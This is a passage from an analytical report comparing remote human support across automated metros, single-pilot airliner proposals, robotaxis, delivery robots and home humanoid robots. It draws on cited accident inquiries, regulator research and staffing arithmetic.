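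A driver then had to drive Train 40 manually to a place where it could rejoin automatic operation, but went the wrong way. The control center had been holding Train 81, with 213 passengers, at KLCC station by manually reserving the route. Controllers lifted the hold too early, according to a Malaysiakini story reposted by the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2021). Train 81 left the station, and the two trains collided head-on at 8:33 pm. Wikipedia's *2021 Kelana Jaya LRT collision* lists 213 people injured, 47 of them seriously.

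The day after the crash, the transport minister blamed the driver's negligence (The Star, *LRT train mishap*, 2021), but the official inquiry's nine-member committee found that both the driver and the control center had disregarded critical procedures (Malay Mail, 2021). The driver had not reported track section numbers to the control center (Free Malaysia Today, *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash*, 2021). Those numbers could have shown the controllers that Train 40 was going the wrong way, but the controllers could also have asked for them before releasing Train 81.

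The Weekend Leader's *KL metro collision due to non-compliance with operating procedures* (2021) reports that the committee also criticized the drivers' operating procedures and made 23 recommendations for improving the existing system. Better procedures would help, but it would be safer to make releasing a second train impossible until someone had confirmed the position of the first.

This accident came from the change to manual driving. The failure of both onboard units had only left an empty train in a tunnel. People then tried to move it without the usual automatic protection, and another train's safety depended on a hold that a controller could lift by mistake. Staff on a highly automated line also get little practice at this kind of work.

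### Safety or just service?

These accidents give some support to the view that controllers mainly keep the service running while interlocking and train protection keep passengers safe. These systems normally keep trains apart without help from the control room. In Yokohama, the control room could not have reacted in time, and the most important repairs were to circuits and software. In Tokyo, a dispatcher did stop the trains, but investigators want this to be done automatically in future.

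This view seems right for collisions between trains under full automatic control. Controllers probably do very little to prevent these collisions, and a metro that relied on them to spot one coming would be badly designed.

Controllers matter much more to safety after the automation has stopped a train or failed. They then decide when to restore power, which trains may move, and whether passengers should stay on board. Their decisions can prevent injuries or, as the cases in Tokyo and Kuala Lumpur show, cause serious harm. Without a control room in Tokyo, the derailed train would still have stopped because the power cut was automatic, but 29 people, eight of them injured, would have been on a viaduct at night with nobody to call or to send help. Risk would have been higher without the remote human, so the control room meets the counterfactual test.

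Accident inquiries can show how controllers fail, but not how often they handle such cases well or how many injuries they prevent, because a stopped train that everyone leaves safely is rarely investigated.

Some of operators' reasons for keeping people also have little to do with accidents. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* lists a "visible and reassuring human presence" among the things that help passengers trust an automated metro. So the fact that the human role has lasted four decades is only partial evidence that it makes trains safer.

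### Why it works better on rails

The guarded track is probably the main reason. UITP's *Global Metro Figures* (2025) includes an exclusive right-of-way in its definition of a metro, and that keeps cars, cyclists and school buses off the track. Controllers therefore seldom have to identify something unfamiliar in front of a moving train. They mostly deal with equipment and passengers, and purpose-built sensors supply much of the information they need. A robotaxi's remote agent, by contrast, gets the questions that the car's software could not resolve.

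Stopping is also safer on rails than on roads. Train protection keeps the next train away from a stopped one, so controllers usually have minutes to decide what to do. No equivalent system protects a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane from the drivers behind it. A stopped train can still become dangerous if there is smoke or passengers climb out, but these dangers usually develop more slowly than a rear-end collision.

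The length of the track limits how many trains can need help. If a power cut stopped all 18 of Yokohama's trains and each needed five minutes of a dispatcher's attention, two dispatchers would get through them in 45 minutes. That is slow, but no more trains would join the queue. A metro line could not expand the way Waymo plans to, from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, because most of the trains would not fit on the track.

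Metro controllers can also use a single command to respond to a problem that affects many trains. The Tokyo dispatcher needed one button to hold the trains at stations and another to stop those that were moving. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's agents had to answer requests from cars one at a time, even though many concerned the same dark signals. Waymo's blackout marker is closer to the railway method because it applies to many cars at once, but it directs them to go rather than stop.

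With so few trains, a metro operator can put drivers back on board when it loses confidence in the automation, as Osaka did for more than six years and Yokohama for about three months. Eighteen trains need at most 18 drivers at a time. Waymo would need 4,000 for its October 2026 fleet, so in practice it could only withdraw the cars.

Control-room staff also cost little per passenger. If a dispatcher oversaw nine trains, each carrying 25 people as the Yokohama train did on a Saturday evening, that dispatcher would be responsible for 225 passengers. Waymo had about 23 moving cars per agent in February 2026. If half were empty, each agent covered about a dozen cars with riders. A metro can therefore afford far more staff per vehicle and has less to gain from cutting them.

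Metro operators also share lessons unusually well. Within a week of the Yokohama crash, the transport ministry had brought together seven companies with unattended lines to discuss it. Community of Metros' *Research* describes a more recent study in which metros compared their staffing and emergency management on automated lines, with a workshop in Madrid in March 2025. Robotaxi companies could share lessons in the same way.

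### What road and home robots could copy

| What helps on a metro | Robotaxis | Robots in homes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only trains use the track | Missing on public streets | Missing, since people and pets move around freely |
| A stopped train is usually safe | True only where the car can get out of traffic | Often true, but not if the robot is carrying something hot or may fall over |
| Track length limits the number of trains | Possible only with a cap on cars in each area | No physical limit on how many robots share one control center |
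| Trained staff can reach the train | Possible in a dense service area | Difficult, though someone who lives there may be close by |
| Staff can rehearse procedures | Possible for blackouts, floods and blocked roads | Harder, because every home is different |

Rehearsal is the easiest of these for a robotaxi company to copy, and it should include the change from automatic to human control. Kuala Lumpur's staff had procedures but didn't follow them. A company could practice recovering a car with a failed computer, with one team moving it and another keeping the rest of the fleet away. It could also design its tools to stop anyone from sending other cars into the area until the recovery team reports that the area is clear.

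Trained staff are harder to provide but worth paying for. Some railway operators don't think remote help is enough. Tokyo Metro, for example, told JAPAN Forward that its trains need a driver on board for emergencies. A robotaxi company can't put an employee in every car, but it can keep crews close to busy districts, as metros do when they staff only some stations.

A cap on the number of cars in each area, based on how many operators and field crews are on duty, would come closest to the protection that track length gives a metro.

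Home robots are much harder to fit into this arrangement. Cutting power makes a train stop, but a two-legged robot may fall when it loses power, possibly onto a child. Its control center may have customers in hundreds of towns and no staff in most of them, so the person living with the robot often has to do what station staff do on a metro. That person needs clear instructions and a simple way to stop the robot safely. People with limited mobility are among those most likely to want such a robot, but they may be unable to stop it or follow the instructions.

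## Can support from the ground replace a second airline pilot?

A metro controller can leave a stopped train in a tunnel while deciding what to do, but an airliner has to keep flying. Even so, aircraft makers are interested in flying large planes with fewer people in the cockpit, and one possible replacement for the missing pilot is someone on the ground.

### Two proposals

In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot on board for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied both and treats single-pilot operations as a possible later step.

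European rules require two pilots on large airliners, and on long flights airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns. Extended minimum-crew operations are meant to reduce the number of extra pilots, but a backup pilot would still be on board, though possibly asleep. On a single-pilot flight, the backup would have to be a computer, another employee on board, or a pilot on the ground, so of the two proposals, this is the one that could depend on remote fallback.

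### What the second pilot does

The two pilots share flying, navigating and talking to air traffic control, which keeps the workload manageable when several things go wrong at once. They also check each other's decisions. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for EASA, describes an A350 simulator session in which a pilot alone at the controls during a medical emergency made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned.

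The second pilot also takes over if the other becomes incapacitated. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airlines, the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 recorded cases. Charter aircraft and airliners differ in many other ways, so the contrast probably exaggerates the second pilot's effect, but it is hard to explain if a second pilot makes no difference.

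Results from simulator studies are more mixed. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) describes about 1,300 exercises in which the pilot flying became subtly incapacitated at a critical moment. Observers thought only 10 would have ended in a crash, but the crews knew an incapacitation was coming. In another study, the other pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice subtle incapacitation, and a quarter of the sessions ended in a simulated crash.

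A second pilot in the cockpit is also exposed to some of the same dangers as the first. DeJohn and colleagues found 47 US airline flights between 1993 and 1998 on which a pilot became incapacitated or impaired, and more than one pilot was affected on three of them. On one, a flight engineer accidentally depressurized the aircraft at 33,000 feet. The engineer and the captain passed out, and the first officer put on an oxygen mask and made an emergency descent. The loss of cabin pressure would not have affected a pilot on the ground.

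### Three designs for ground support

NASA and its partners have studied several ways to provide this help. Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, in *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, describe a lone pilot who gets support from onboard automation, ground operators or both. The main ground designs differ in how much of one person's attention each flight gets:

- A dispatcher follows many flights and turns to one when it gets into trouble, handing the others to colleagues.
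- A dedicated ground copilot works with one flight at a time and does much of what a first officer does now.
- A "harbor pilot", named after the pilots who guide ships into port, knows one area of busy airspace and helps flights arriving and departing there.

A dedicated ground copilot for the whole flight would come closest to today's arrangement. But Rutten and colleagues call this unrealistic in their single-pilot report, because the airline would still employ two pilots per flight, and the two would find it harder to communicate. To save money, flights would therefore have to share ground pilots.

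Sharing a ground pilot among flights gives that pilot little practice at flying, because the job is mostly watching. Schmid and Stanton (2019) discuss rotating pilots between the cockpit and the ground, but still regard the loss of skill as a problem to solve. Rotation seems sensible, though it would make ground pilots as expensive as the pilots they replace.

### What the simulators found

One NASA experiment compared captains and first officers who sat together with pairs who sat apart. The separated pilots acknowledged each other less and knew less about what the other was doing or deciding. A faster connection wouldn't remove these effects of separation, although shared displays might reduce them.

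A later NASA study with 35 commercial pilots tested the dispatcher design. The ground operator handed off the other aircraft and gave dedicated help to one that faced a demanding diversion. Some operators already knew something about the flight's situation when they began helping, while others knew very little. Johnson (2015), in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, reports no evidence that starting with less knowledge affected the operators' workload, or their awareness while giving dedicated help. With suitable displays, they could assist immediately.

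That gives some support to the idea that a stranger can join a flight in trouble. But a study of this size could easily miss a small effect, and the operators it tested had a working pilot to talk to and colleagues to take their other flights. It is much weaker evidence that an operator could take over from an unconscious pilot after months without an incident, or help a flight when every colleague is busy too.

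Other experiments removed the second pilot without adding anyone on the ground. In a German study, 14 pilots flew short approaches in an A320 simulator, alone and in pairs, in normal conditions, in turbulence and with an abnormal situation. Workload seemed to be a problem mainly in the abnormal situations. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, compared full, reduced and single-pilot crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, where the failures included the damaged drive shaft that Kramer, Etherington and colleagues analyze. These results suggest that ground support matters most when something has gone wrong, and a single cause can create problems on many flights at once.

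### What EASA concluded

The research for EASA focused on extended minimum-crew operations and included a survey of pilots as well as experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The lone pilot's shift in the experiments was based on 150 minutes, including the time the resting pilot needed to wake up and be briefed.

Waking up is a central difficulty. Earlier research suggests that people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. Crews in the A320 experiment showed no such effect in their performance, and handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest. However, the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would allow much less time to respond. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully, and in that time the resting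 pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask.

The pilot at the controls may not stay alert either. In the A320 experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the lone pilot's shift, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The lone pilot also can't leave the seat during a 150-minute shift, but healthy pilots go only a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average.

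Rutten and colleagues thought a system for detecting incapacitation should work as well as a fellow pilot, and they found none that did. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, though many cargo flights have no cabin crew. With those checks, a pilot who passed out at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as the 90 seconds in the earlier simulator study.

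In June 2025, the researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, they could not show that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as flying with two pilots. They did not show that these operations would be less safe. Their conclusion partly reflects missing evidence, because manufacturers had not given them details of several systems meant to support the lone pilot. But the manufacturers want the rule changed, so it is reasonable to expect them to supply that evidence.

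The single-pilot report found further obstacles. An aircraft would need to detect a pilot's incapacitation almost instantly near the ground, then choose an airport and land by itself. It would need these abilities even with a ground pilot, because the connection might fail. The researchers also thought too little was known about how ground pilots would perform in a sudden emergency after long periods of boredom.

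AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) described the outcome as a pause. EASA now plans to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness, and to gain experience using it with two-pilot crews. It will reconsider smaller crews only if the technology proves beneficial with two pilots.

Work on the technology has continued. The EU-funded RESPONSE project is studying automation for cases where a single pilot is incapacitated, and the effects on air traffic controllers, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA was moving toward specific requirements for different uses of AI, and companies demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. Such requirements could also help two-pilot crews, so they don't by themselves bring single-pilot airliners closer.

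That same month, the FAA withdrew its single-pilot authorization for some Cessna Citation business jets, which are much smaller than airliners, citing safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the former rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The decision illustrates how a safe single-pilot design also depends on operators following its conditions.

### What each side argues

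Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits already automate most of a cruise flight, and that better automation, procedures and training can cover what the second pilot does now. Harris (2023), in *Single-pilot airline operations*, reports that Embraer promised single-pilot capability by 2025, that Airbus had suggested its A350 freighter as a candidate, and that Boeing had flown experiments in which software made some of the pilot's decisions. ATI's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), from a British aerospace research institute, adds that work on single-pilot cockpits would produce useful technology however many pilots are on board, which is a good reason to do the research but not to remove a pilot.

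Airlines would gain mainly from lower crew costs and from needing fewer new pilots as air travel grows. Participants at a NASA meeting on single-pilot flight generally saw cost savings as the biggest motive but disagreed about whether airlines would achieve them. The final report for EASA predicted little economic benefit from extended minimum-crew operations unless regulators also let crews work longer, and it found no sign of such a change.

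The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, says the purpose of the proposal is to allow longer working limits. It regards extended minimum-crew operations as a first step toward single-pilot flights. In the United States, ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) argues that two pilots are key to safety and security and also learn from each other. The union's campaign material adds that the pilot flying would have to take on part of the monitoring pilot's work, and cites research in which two-pilot crews kept to their flight path better. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that other aviation workers had joined the campaign.

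The unions' main technical objections match what EASA's researchers found, though the unions are also protecting jobs, just as manufacturers are trying to sell aircraft. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) makes similar points about incapacitation and the limits of sensors, but it is not fully independent support because Simons was also a subcontractor on the EASA project.

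The unions' case for keeping a second pilot is strongest for today's airliners and would be weaker for one that could reliably detect an unconscious pilot and land itself.

### How many ground pilots would 1,000 flights need?

Suppose 1,000 single-pilot airliners are in the air at all times, each flight lasts two hours, and each incapacitation occupies a ground pilot for two hours. The number of ground pilots needed depends heavily on what counts as incapacitation.

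DeJohn and colleagues found 0.045 incapacitations per 100,000 flight hours, or about four a year for this fleet. (The single-pilot report for EASA cites the study for a tenth of that rate, apparently because of a conversion error.) Their rate covers crews of two or more, so a lone pilot's should be about half as high, or about two a year for the fleet. *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots* (Evans and Radcliffe, 2012) supports that estimate. It found that 0.25% of British commercial pilots were incapacitated in a year, on or off duty, which would mean 2.5 incapacitations a year among 1,000 pilots always in the air.

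Australia's figure is much higher. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilot incapacitation occurrences 2010–2014* (2016) counted one incapacitation in every 34,000 airline flights. Half came from stomach illnesses such as food poisoning, and 13% from people pointing lasers at aircraft. In the survey for EASA, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably include a lot of ordinary tiredness.

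The figures in the table are based on the full published rates and the assumption that events are independent. The last column applies the much stricter kind of standard that engineers use for failures that could destroy an airliner.

| Source of the rate | Events a year in the fleet | Ground pilots needed to answer 999 in 1,000 events at once | Ground pilots needed for less than one unanswered event per billion flight hours |
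| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeJohn and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| ATSB | 129 | 2 | 3 |
| Pilot survey for EASA | 17,520 | 12 | 18 |

So even if every subtle case needed two hours of help, 18 ground pilots could cover 1,000 flights. At the lowest rate, the difficulty is giving ground pilots enough practice rather than finding enough of them. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes at least four people, so each would deal with about one real incapacitation a year.

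Incapacitation is only one reason a pilot might need help. If one flight in 100 also needed an hour of dedicated help with a fault or diversion, five ground pilots would be busy on average, and the airline would need 14 on duty to answer 999 of 1,000 requests immediately. If every flight got its own ground copilot for the first and last 20 minutes, when the aircraft is closest to the ground, about 333 would be busy at any moment. The airline would still need far fewer people than with 1,000 copilots, but many more than it would need for incapacitation alone.

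### When one cause affects many flights

A storm can cause many flights to need help at once, as the San Francisco blackout did with robotaxis, so estimates that assume independent events can be a poor guide. Suppose a storm closes a major airport and 200 flights each need 15 minutes of help with a diversion. With 12 ground pilots, the last flight would wait four hours, and would probably run out of fuel before then. Helping all 200 within an hour would take 50 ground pilots. The operator in NASA's experiment handed other flights to colleagues, but ground pilots couldn't do that in this storm.

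Most of those 200 flights would still land safely, because each has a pilot who can divert without help. But workload would rise across the fleet while nobody was free to check the pilots' decisions. With today's crews, every flight already has a second pilot on board, so the number of helpers grows with the number of aircraft in trouble.

Food poisoning could cause a similar problem. Airlines prevent both pilots on a flight from getting sick together by giving them different meals. With only one pilot per flight, the same meal could still sicken pilots on many flights at once. If one caterer's chicken incapacitated 20 lone pilots on the same evening, and 12 ground pilots each took over one flight, eight flights would have no human help. Airlines could reduce this risk by varying meals between flights as well.

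If a fault cuts the datalink to all 1,000 flights, extra ground pilots won't help. In a two-hour outage, the chance that at least one lone pilot is incapacitated is about one in 1,100 at DeJohn and colleagues' rate and one in 34 at the Australian rate. Either risk is too high for a predictable kind of fault if the aircraft can't land by itself. If it can, the outage alone should rarely be dangerous.

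A cyberattack could be worse because it can create the need for help and cut off that help at the same time. An attacker might disrupt the datalink while jamming satellite navigation, which would raise the pilots' workload. If ground pilots can take control of an aircraft, an attacker who got into the ground station might be able to do the same. A copilot in the cockpit doesn't create that risk. Limiting ground pilots to giving advice would reduce the risk, but then they couldn't replace an unconscious pilot.

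### Why robotaxis have gone further

A shared pool of helpers is a weaker backup for aircraft than for cars, largely because aircraft have less time to wait for help. A robotaxi that gets no answer can usually stop, and in the earlier queue example a stationary car could wait 88 minutes. An airliner must reach a runway before it runs out of fuel, and a problem near the ground may leave only seconds to respond.

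Remote support only partly explains why taxi companies could remove the driver, since their cars have to avoid collisions without it. The closest equivalent to a driverless taxi in aviation is an airliner that can complete a flight on its own, not one that relies on a single pilot. Some small aircraft already have automatic landing systems that a passenger can activate with a button if the pilot collapses. A proven version for airliners would give them something like a minimal risk condition and make ground support much less critical.

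Aviation and robotaxi regulators also differ in the proof they require, mainly for staffing. Both want evidence before they allow a new kind of operation. But EASA expects an airline to prove that flying with fewer pilots is as safe before it removes one. Once a robotaxi company has permission to operate, California requires it to explain how it sets its staffing, but not to prove that a smaller control room is as safe as the old one.

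Airlines would also find it harder than Waymo to collect evidence of safety. DeJohn and colleagues' figures include 217 accidents in about 54 million US airline flights, or one in 250,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a new kind of operation has no higher accident rate would take about 750,000 consecutive flights without an accident. A trial with 20 long-haul aircraft, each making two flights a day, would take 51 years to fly that many. Waymo completes 750,000 rides in about two weeks, though researchers would still need far more rides to compare rates of fatal crashes, which are rare.

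Money probably also explains some of the difference. If a copilot costs $200 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 people, removing the copilot saves each passenger about $1.33 an hour. Removing a taxi driver who costs $30 an hour saves a lone passenger $30 an hour. These wages are illustrative, but the gap is so large that airlines have much less to gain per passenger from taking the risk.

Robotaxi companies could still copy EASA's plan to test new technology before removing the people it might replace. A company that wanted to halve its control room staff could send all requests to half the operators for several months while the others stayed on duty as backup. Before cutting any jobs, it could count how many requests the smaller team answered late or wrongly, including during a replayed blackout.

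## Is the remote operator a temporary crutch?

Companies that operate robots often suggest that they will need remote operators less and less. This can mean that each robot will need help less often, that the company will employ fewer operators, or that it will employ none. A lower request rate doesn't guarantee fewer operators. If requests per mile fall by 80% while the fleet drives five times as many miles, the company needs as many operators as before.

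### What companies have promised

None of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey in early 2026 gave a date for running without remote staff. Waymo expects staffing to follow its falling request rate, but gave no number or date. It also wrote that it would "maintain a mix of local and international" remote staff as it expanded around the world. Waymo seems to be planning to keep its remote staff but expand it more slowly than its fleet.

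In its letter of March 26, 2026, Tesla promised to "continue to build robust remote assistance operations" as its service expands. Zoox made no forecast, but it retrains its remote staff when it extends its service area, presumably because it expects its vehicles to need new kinds of help there.

Some announcements of "driverless" service mean only that no staff member rides in the car. Baidu said in February 2025 that Apollo Go had become fully driverless throughout mainland China, but it still had staff in a control room.

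Even that step has taken some companies far longer than they predicted. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's Austin service began in June 2025, with an employee in each car to watch the software. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August 2026 that, after slow progress, the cars seemed to be operating fully autonomously.

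In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, wrote that its cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. He saw little reason to eliminate it, because he thought reducing it much further would save little money and human review was useful in some situations. Vogt was defending Cruise against criticism at the time, but his point about cost is consistent with the earlier estimate that Waymo's remote agents cost about 9 cents a mile.

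### Why 99.2% of the distance can hide a lot of help

Delivery robots are slower and far lighter than cars, so they might be the first to manage without remote operators. Some of the most detailed figures come from Baemin, a South Korean food delivery platform whose robots have carried groceries around part of Seoul's Gangnam district since February 2025. They cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, according to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. The figure is a share of distance, although the headline refers to journeys.

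Suppose an operator steers a robot across one 20-meter road on every 2.5 km trip. The operator controls it for 0.8% of the distance, so the robot scores 99.2% for autonomy, even though it needs a person at the most dangerous point of every trip. Answering a request from a stopped robot adds no operator-controlled distance, so it may not lower the score.

Baemin's robots drive more than 7,000 km a month, and 0.8% of that is about 56 km. If a typical intervention covers 20 meters, the fleet needs about 2,800 a month, or nearly seven in each hour of its 14-hour day. If it covers 200 meters, the fleet needs fewer than one an hour. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) claims in its headline that remote staff steer the robots through every crosswalk. The published figures neither show this nor rule it out.

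Woowa Brothers, the company behind Baemin, also reports a more useful measure, interventions per delivery, which has fallen to about one-eighth of its initial level. The company gives no absolute number. Over the same period, the fleet grew from four robots to more than 20, and its monthly autonomous distance rose 125-fold. Average distance per order rose 17% between March 2025 and October 2026, so monthly deliveries probably rose about 107-fold. At one-eighth of the old rate, the fleet would still need roughly 13 times as many interventions a month as at launch.

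One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three, partly because the job has changed. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but now the system gives them a task only when a robot needs help. Operators who aren't watching can't step in unasked, so the number of interventions could fall even if the robots had not improved. They also lose the chance to catch mistakes that the software doesn't notice.

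The company's robotics head, Kim Byung-oh, has not promised to remove the operators. In August, he said that the robots did about 99% of their driving alone and that the company was still working to reduce the last 1% (전, 2026, *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*). The company now wants to send its robots into high-rise apartment buildings (변, 2026, *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*). The robots achieved the 99.2% outdoors, in one neighborhood, so elevators and doorsteps will probably lead to new kinds of requests to the operators.

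### Serve, Starship and Coco

Serve Robotics, which delivers food in American cities, announced in January 2022 that its robots had begun completing some deliveries with no human in the loop. Nearly five years later, it still has human supervisors. In December 2026, according to Rojas, the company said a new navigation model had cut their interventions by a third and raised the robots' speed by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places.

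Serve's improvement may not reduce the number of supervisors it needs. If the one-third cut in interventions is per mile, a robot that travels 1.5 times as far in an hour needs as many interventions per hour as before. Each supervisor could then handle more deliveries, but not more robots. In places where the speed didn't change, the supervisors' work would fall by a third.

NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* credits Serve with a 99.8% completion rate over more than 100,000 deliveries. A robot can complete a delivery after ten interventions, so this figure measures reliability for the customer, not how often the robot needed human help. BTW Media points out that Serve hasn't published its intervention rate. Passersby also help robots in ways that no control room records. Rojas describes research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed stuck delivery robots.

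Serve treats its human supervisors as both a protection and a hazard. Its head of safety, Streeter (2026), writes in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that safe delivery requires oversight, among other things. In an investor filing, Serve Robotics (2025) listed supervisors' errors among its risks. The two positions are consistent, and both broadly apply to remote fallback in general.

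Starship, the largest of these companies, has made more than 10 million deliveries and has over 3,000 robots in eight countries, according to 전. For years it has described its robots as about 99% autonomous, but that figure has the same weakness as Baemin's. One request for every 100 deliveries would still have meant more than 100,000 requests.

Coco, a delivery robot company in Los Angeles, best fits the idea of the remote operator as a temporary crutch. It started in 2020 with people steering its robots remotely, and planned from the beginning to need them less. In October 2025 it set up a research lab to train navigation software on the data from those years of human driving, aiming to make deliveries cheaper.

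### Humanoids at home

Remote operators of humanoid robots often do the robots' work themselves. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a home robot that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to operate it through a virtual-reality headset. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot that month, a person controlled it throughout, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told Stern that NEO would do most household tasks by itself in 2026, though not always well.

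1X can't sustain this kind of help at the monthly fee it charges. If an operator costs $30 an hour, the whole fee would pay for about 17 hours of work a month, or 33 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. 1X needs its software to take over most of the chores, and the recordings of people doing them are partly meant to make that possible.

Privacy is another reason to remove the remote operator from homes. 1X says that its staff can connect only with the owner's approval, that owners can mark rooms as off limits, and that the software can blur people. These measures are sensible, but blurring people doesn't hide a prescription on the kitchen table. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2022 that contract workers who labeled images from test versions of iRobot's robot vacuums had shared some of the images online, including one of a woman on the toilet. The people in those homes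 had agreed to data collection, but surely not to having the images shared online.

Requiring the owner's approval also creates a safety problem. A person who has collapsed can't approve a connection, and that is when a remote operator could be most useful. Owners could approve some connections in advance, for example by letting an operator look through the cameras if the robot finds someone on the floor who doesn't respond. The company would have to test such a rule carefully, because a false alarm could let a stranger see into the owner's bedroom.

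Other humanoid companies reveal little about how much help their robots get. At an event in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and talked with guests with remote help from people. Figure, an American company, promotes its robots as running on their own software. It listed zero human interventions per shift as a target for its work at a BMW factory, but the target doesn't show how often people actually intervened. Demonstrations are weak evidence for or against autonomy unless a company states how often people stepped in.

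### Reasons to call it a crutch

Help requests seem to fall with experience, at least in places the robots already know. Waymo, Baemin and Serve all report lower rates in some form. At Motional, static obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions to about 6%, but that change in share doesn't show how much total requests changed. If all other kinds of request stayed as common as before, total requests fell by 89%. If the total stayed the same, the other kinds became more than nine times as common. The actual change could be between these two cases or outside them.

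Operators' answers can also become training data that makes the operators unnecessary. Motional intends this, and Coco is trying to achieve it with its recordings. But robots can also learn from people who aren't operating them. Sunday, a California startup, trains its home robot on data from people doing chores in sensor-equipped gloves.

Training on operators' answers can also spread their mistakes. If a company added an answer like the Austin agent's mistaken "No" to its training data without checking it, the software could learn to pass other school buses without asking an operator. Reviewing operators' answers therefore matters more as a company gets better at learning from them.

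Operators get worse at the job when they are rarely needed, because they get little practice with hard cases and become more likely to approve whatever the robot proposes. Drills with planted errors can counter this, but they cost money, and a company may reasonably question employing operators whose work is mostly drills. If operators still miss many of the errors after training, their answers may no longer be worth making the robot wait.

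Software is also faster than a remote operator. Waymo's cars already resolve most of their requests before an agent replies, so those replies are redundant. Speed matters much less when a car has stopped at a police cordon, where the difficulty is understanding what the officers want.

These arguments give good reason to expect that operators will be less useful for routine help, answering fewer questions per mile about cones, double-parked vans and empty cabins. But they don't show that the number will reach zero or that the remaining cases will be harmless.

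### Reasons to expect people to stay

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have kept meeting situations for which they have no script as the company has expanded to 15 US cities. Some of this is due to the fleet's mileage. At February's rate, the fleet drives about 208 million miles a year, so about twice a year it meets the kind of event that happens once in 100 million miles, which is beyond any human driver's experience.

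Suppose the software could handle everything except 500 kinds of event, each of which happens once in 100 million miles. The fleet would still meet nearly three of these events a day, and a fleet five times as large would meet about 14, so even excellent software would leave some work for a person every day.

Fourteen requests a day, though, spread over the nearly 300 people who staff Waymo's 70 seats, would give each person about one request every three weeks, which is too seldom to keep their skills up. New situations mean that cars will still need help, but they don't prove that the help has to be remote. If a car can park safely and wait for a field crew, the remote operator saves time but isn't needed for safety.

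Police, firefighters and passengers need someone to talk to. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who fell asleep and woke to find firefighters opening the door. Better driving software would not have prevented the call, because someone had to decide whether a silent passenger was asleep or having a medical emergency.

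Software could take over part of this too. During the San Francisco blackout, an AI system could have answered all 31 calls from emergency dispatchers without putting anyone on hold, noted where each car was, and told the dispatchers when a crew would arrive. It could not have supplied more crews, and Waymo would still have had to decide how far to trust it with an order to move a car near a fire. Fleets seem likely to need someone with authority for longer than they need someone to answer calls.

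Accountability is a weaker reason to keep operators than it seems. Some choices need a person who can answer for them, but the theory of meaningful human control allows that person to be a manager who set the rule months earlier. An operator who gets a few seconds, a camera view and a yes-or-no question is poorly placed to take that responsibility, and keeping one on duty for that purpose would mostly give the company someone to blame.

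The best reason to keep remote operators is that someone must be able to stop a whole fleet after a shared fault. Ordinary mistakes become rarer as a fleet gains experience, but each software update can add a new mistake to every robot on the same day. The robots may not alert an operator, because software with a blind spot can assign high confidence to the same wrong decision across the fleet. A company also can't rely entirely on software that may be at fault to decide whether to stop the fleet.

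### What happened to elevator attendants

Elevators once relied on human operators too. Attendants drove them with a lever, lined the car up with each floor and worked the doors. Push-button elevators existed by the 1890s, but attendants remained common in large American buildings until the 1950s, partly because passengers distrusted a car that nobody was driving. The job then almost disappeared.

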